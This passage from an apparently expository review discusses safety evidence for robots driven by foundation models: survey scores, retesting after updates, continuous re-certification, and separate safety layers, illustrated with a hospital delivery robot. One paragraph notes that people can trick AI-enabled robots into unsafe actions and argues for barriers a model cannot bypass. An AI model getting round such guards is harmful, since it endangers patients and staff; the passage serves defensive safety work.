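In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) examined how much of what industry needs appears in published research. They drew up 149 criteria in 11 groups and applied them to 324 models that can handle objects. Because this required 48,276 decisions, they used a language model, GPT-5.1, to assess each paper against one criterion at a time.

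The highest-rated model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12% of the criteria. Safety and compliance had the lowest coverage of any group of criteria. Only 11 papers (3.4%) met any of its criteria, and the average paper met 0.3% of them. Among the 50 highest-rated models, 22% met at least one. The survey found text about reacting to danger in real time in 81% of the papers, but rated only one as meeting the criterion.

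These scores are probably somewhat too low. In a check on three papers, GPT-5.1's decisions matched a human expert's 96.6% of the time, but it missed 7 of the 31 criteria the expert accepted. It also had instructions to reject anything a paper did not clearly support. More importantly, the survey rates only what papers document. A company could add a certified laser stop to a robot that runs any of these models, and the model's paper would not mention it. The low scores therefore suggest that a manufacturer will find little in the research literature to support its safety case, but they don't show that the finished robots are dangerous. The survey did not rate models built only for navigation.

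### When the model changes

Even evidence of capability can depend heavily on the setup. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) warns that a laboratory can download a published model, run its developers' own code on a task from its training, and find that it almost always fails. The cause may be a software setting or a different camera, gripper or controller. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds that safety evidence does not automatically transfer even when the capability does.

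For the hospital robot, how much evidence survives depends on what changed:

| Change | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to gather again |
|---|---|---|
| New navigation model | Braking distance, scanner tests, failure rate of the stop | Wrong deliveries, blocked exits, behaviour near stairs |
| Heavier cabinet | Scanner tests | Braking distance, zone size, impact energy |
| New glass doors | Braking distance, failure rate of the stop | Glass detection, routes past the doors |

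The safety argument holds only if someone tracks which versions of each component were tested. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes recording these versions for each test and marking the test as out of date when one of them changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that a local check may be enough if the new component keeps to the agreed interface. If the interface changes, wider claims may fail too. A robot with a learned guard needs more testing, because a new model can put the guard in situations it has never handled. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends testing the updated model together with its monitor, filter and fallback.

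A new model can have a higher average success rate than the old one and still introduce a new danger. Suppose the old model completes 95 of 100 test routes and the new one completes 97. The new model may complete all five routes the old one failed but fail three that the old one completed, and one of those three may pass the stairs. The team therefore has to compare the results route by route.

Retesting on the robot also takes time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one delivery in 1,000 goes to the wrong place, the hospital needs about 3,000 deliveries without a mistake, or 60 days at 50 a day. If the manufacturer updates the model every month, no version will have enough evidence. The manufacturer could update less often, or rely on the badge lock in the safety case so that the model's error rate doesn't have to be so low.

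Warning signs can provide some information before anyone is hurt. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends linking live safety indicators to the claims they support and setting thresholds for alerts. If the laser stop activates three times as often per kilometre after an update, the new model may be driving closer to people.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose checking continuously whether a robot still matches its certificate. They define a region *B* of certified conditions and behaviour, and measure how far the system's current state *S*(*t*) lies outside it:

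Δ(*t*) = the smallest distance from *S*(*t*) to any point in *B*

Re-certification follows only when the measurements cross a set threshold. If the robot's behaviour drifts too far, it loses some permissions and may need a full re-evaluation. If the building changes too much, the old certificate no longer covers it, and the robot needs a new certificate or a revised operating domain. A robot can lose permissions automatically, but only people can extend them. Eide and Holt also distinguish withdrawing permission from stopping the robot, so a robot that loses permission in a doorway could move aside before it stops.

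The plan is sensible, but it's hard to measure how much a robot's behaviour has changed from one month to the next. Eide and Holt acknowledge that in practice this would require a set of indirect measurements. They have no validated thresholds and have not tested the framework. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how a robot's surroundings will change, found little direct evidence on automatic re-certification. For now, a manufacturer has a stronger safety argument if it uses fixed versions and a list of tests to repeat.

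### Whether a separate safety function is enough

Many engineers would prefer to leave the foundation model out of the safety argument entirely. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) adds a separate safety layer after the model and reports consistently safe execution with little loss of performance. The hospital example suggests that hazards other than collisions can also be handled outside the model, since a closed door can keep the robot away from the stairs and a badge lock can guard against most misdeliveries. Neither measure requires the robot to understand anything, and both still work after the model changes.

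Experts have to write the safety layer's constraints by hand, so the constraints cover only dangers they have thought of. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a physical filter can't tell when handing someone a knife is dangerous. A hospital robot could also endanger patients with weak immune systems by carrying a contaminated tray into their ward, even if it touches no one. During a cardiac arrest, the robot may need to leave the corridor quickly, and a rule that only stops the robot can't make it do that.

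People can also cause such failures deliberately, by tricking AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for layered guardrails that take context into account. Kim, Chen and colleagues want separate checks on plans and movements, and argue that safety training inside the model can't replace a barrier the model can't bypass. But a check that recognises a contaminated tray probably needs its own learned model. The manufacturer then has to provide evidence of how often that model is wrong, which is part of the original problem.

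The safety argument depends mainly on whether a team can list the dangerous situations in advance and deal with each by simple means. A team probably can for a delivery robot with fixed stops on one hospital floor, and the safety case should then rest almost entirely on separation. The remaining gaps, such as emergencies in the corridor, are small enough to address with staff procedures and a pilot trial. The maker of a household robot that accepts any spoken request can't list every request or every home, and a rule strict enough to cover them all would prevent much of the work that people bought the robot to do. The maker would therefore need evidence about the model's own judgement, and no published study of a navigation foundation model comes close to providing it.
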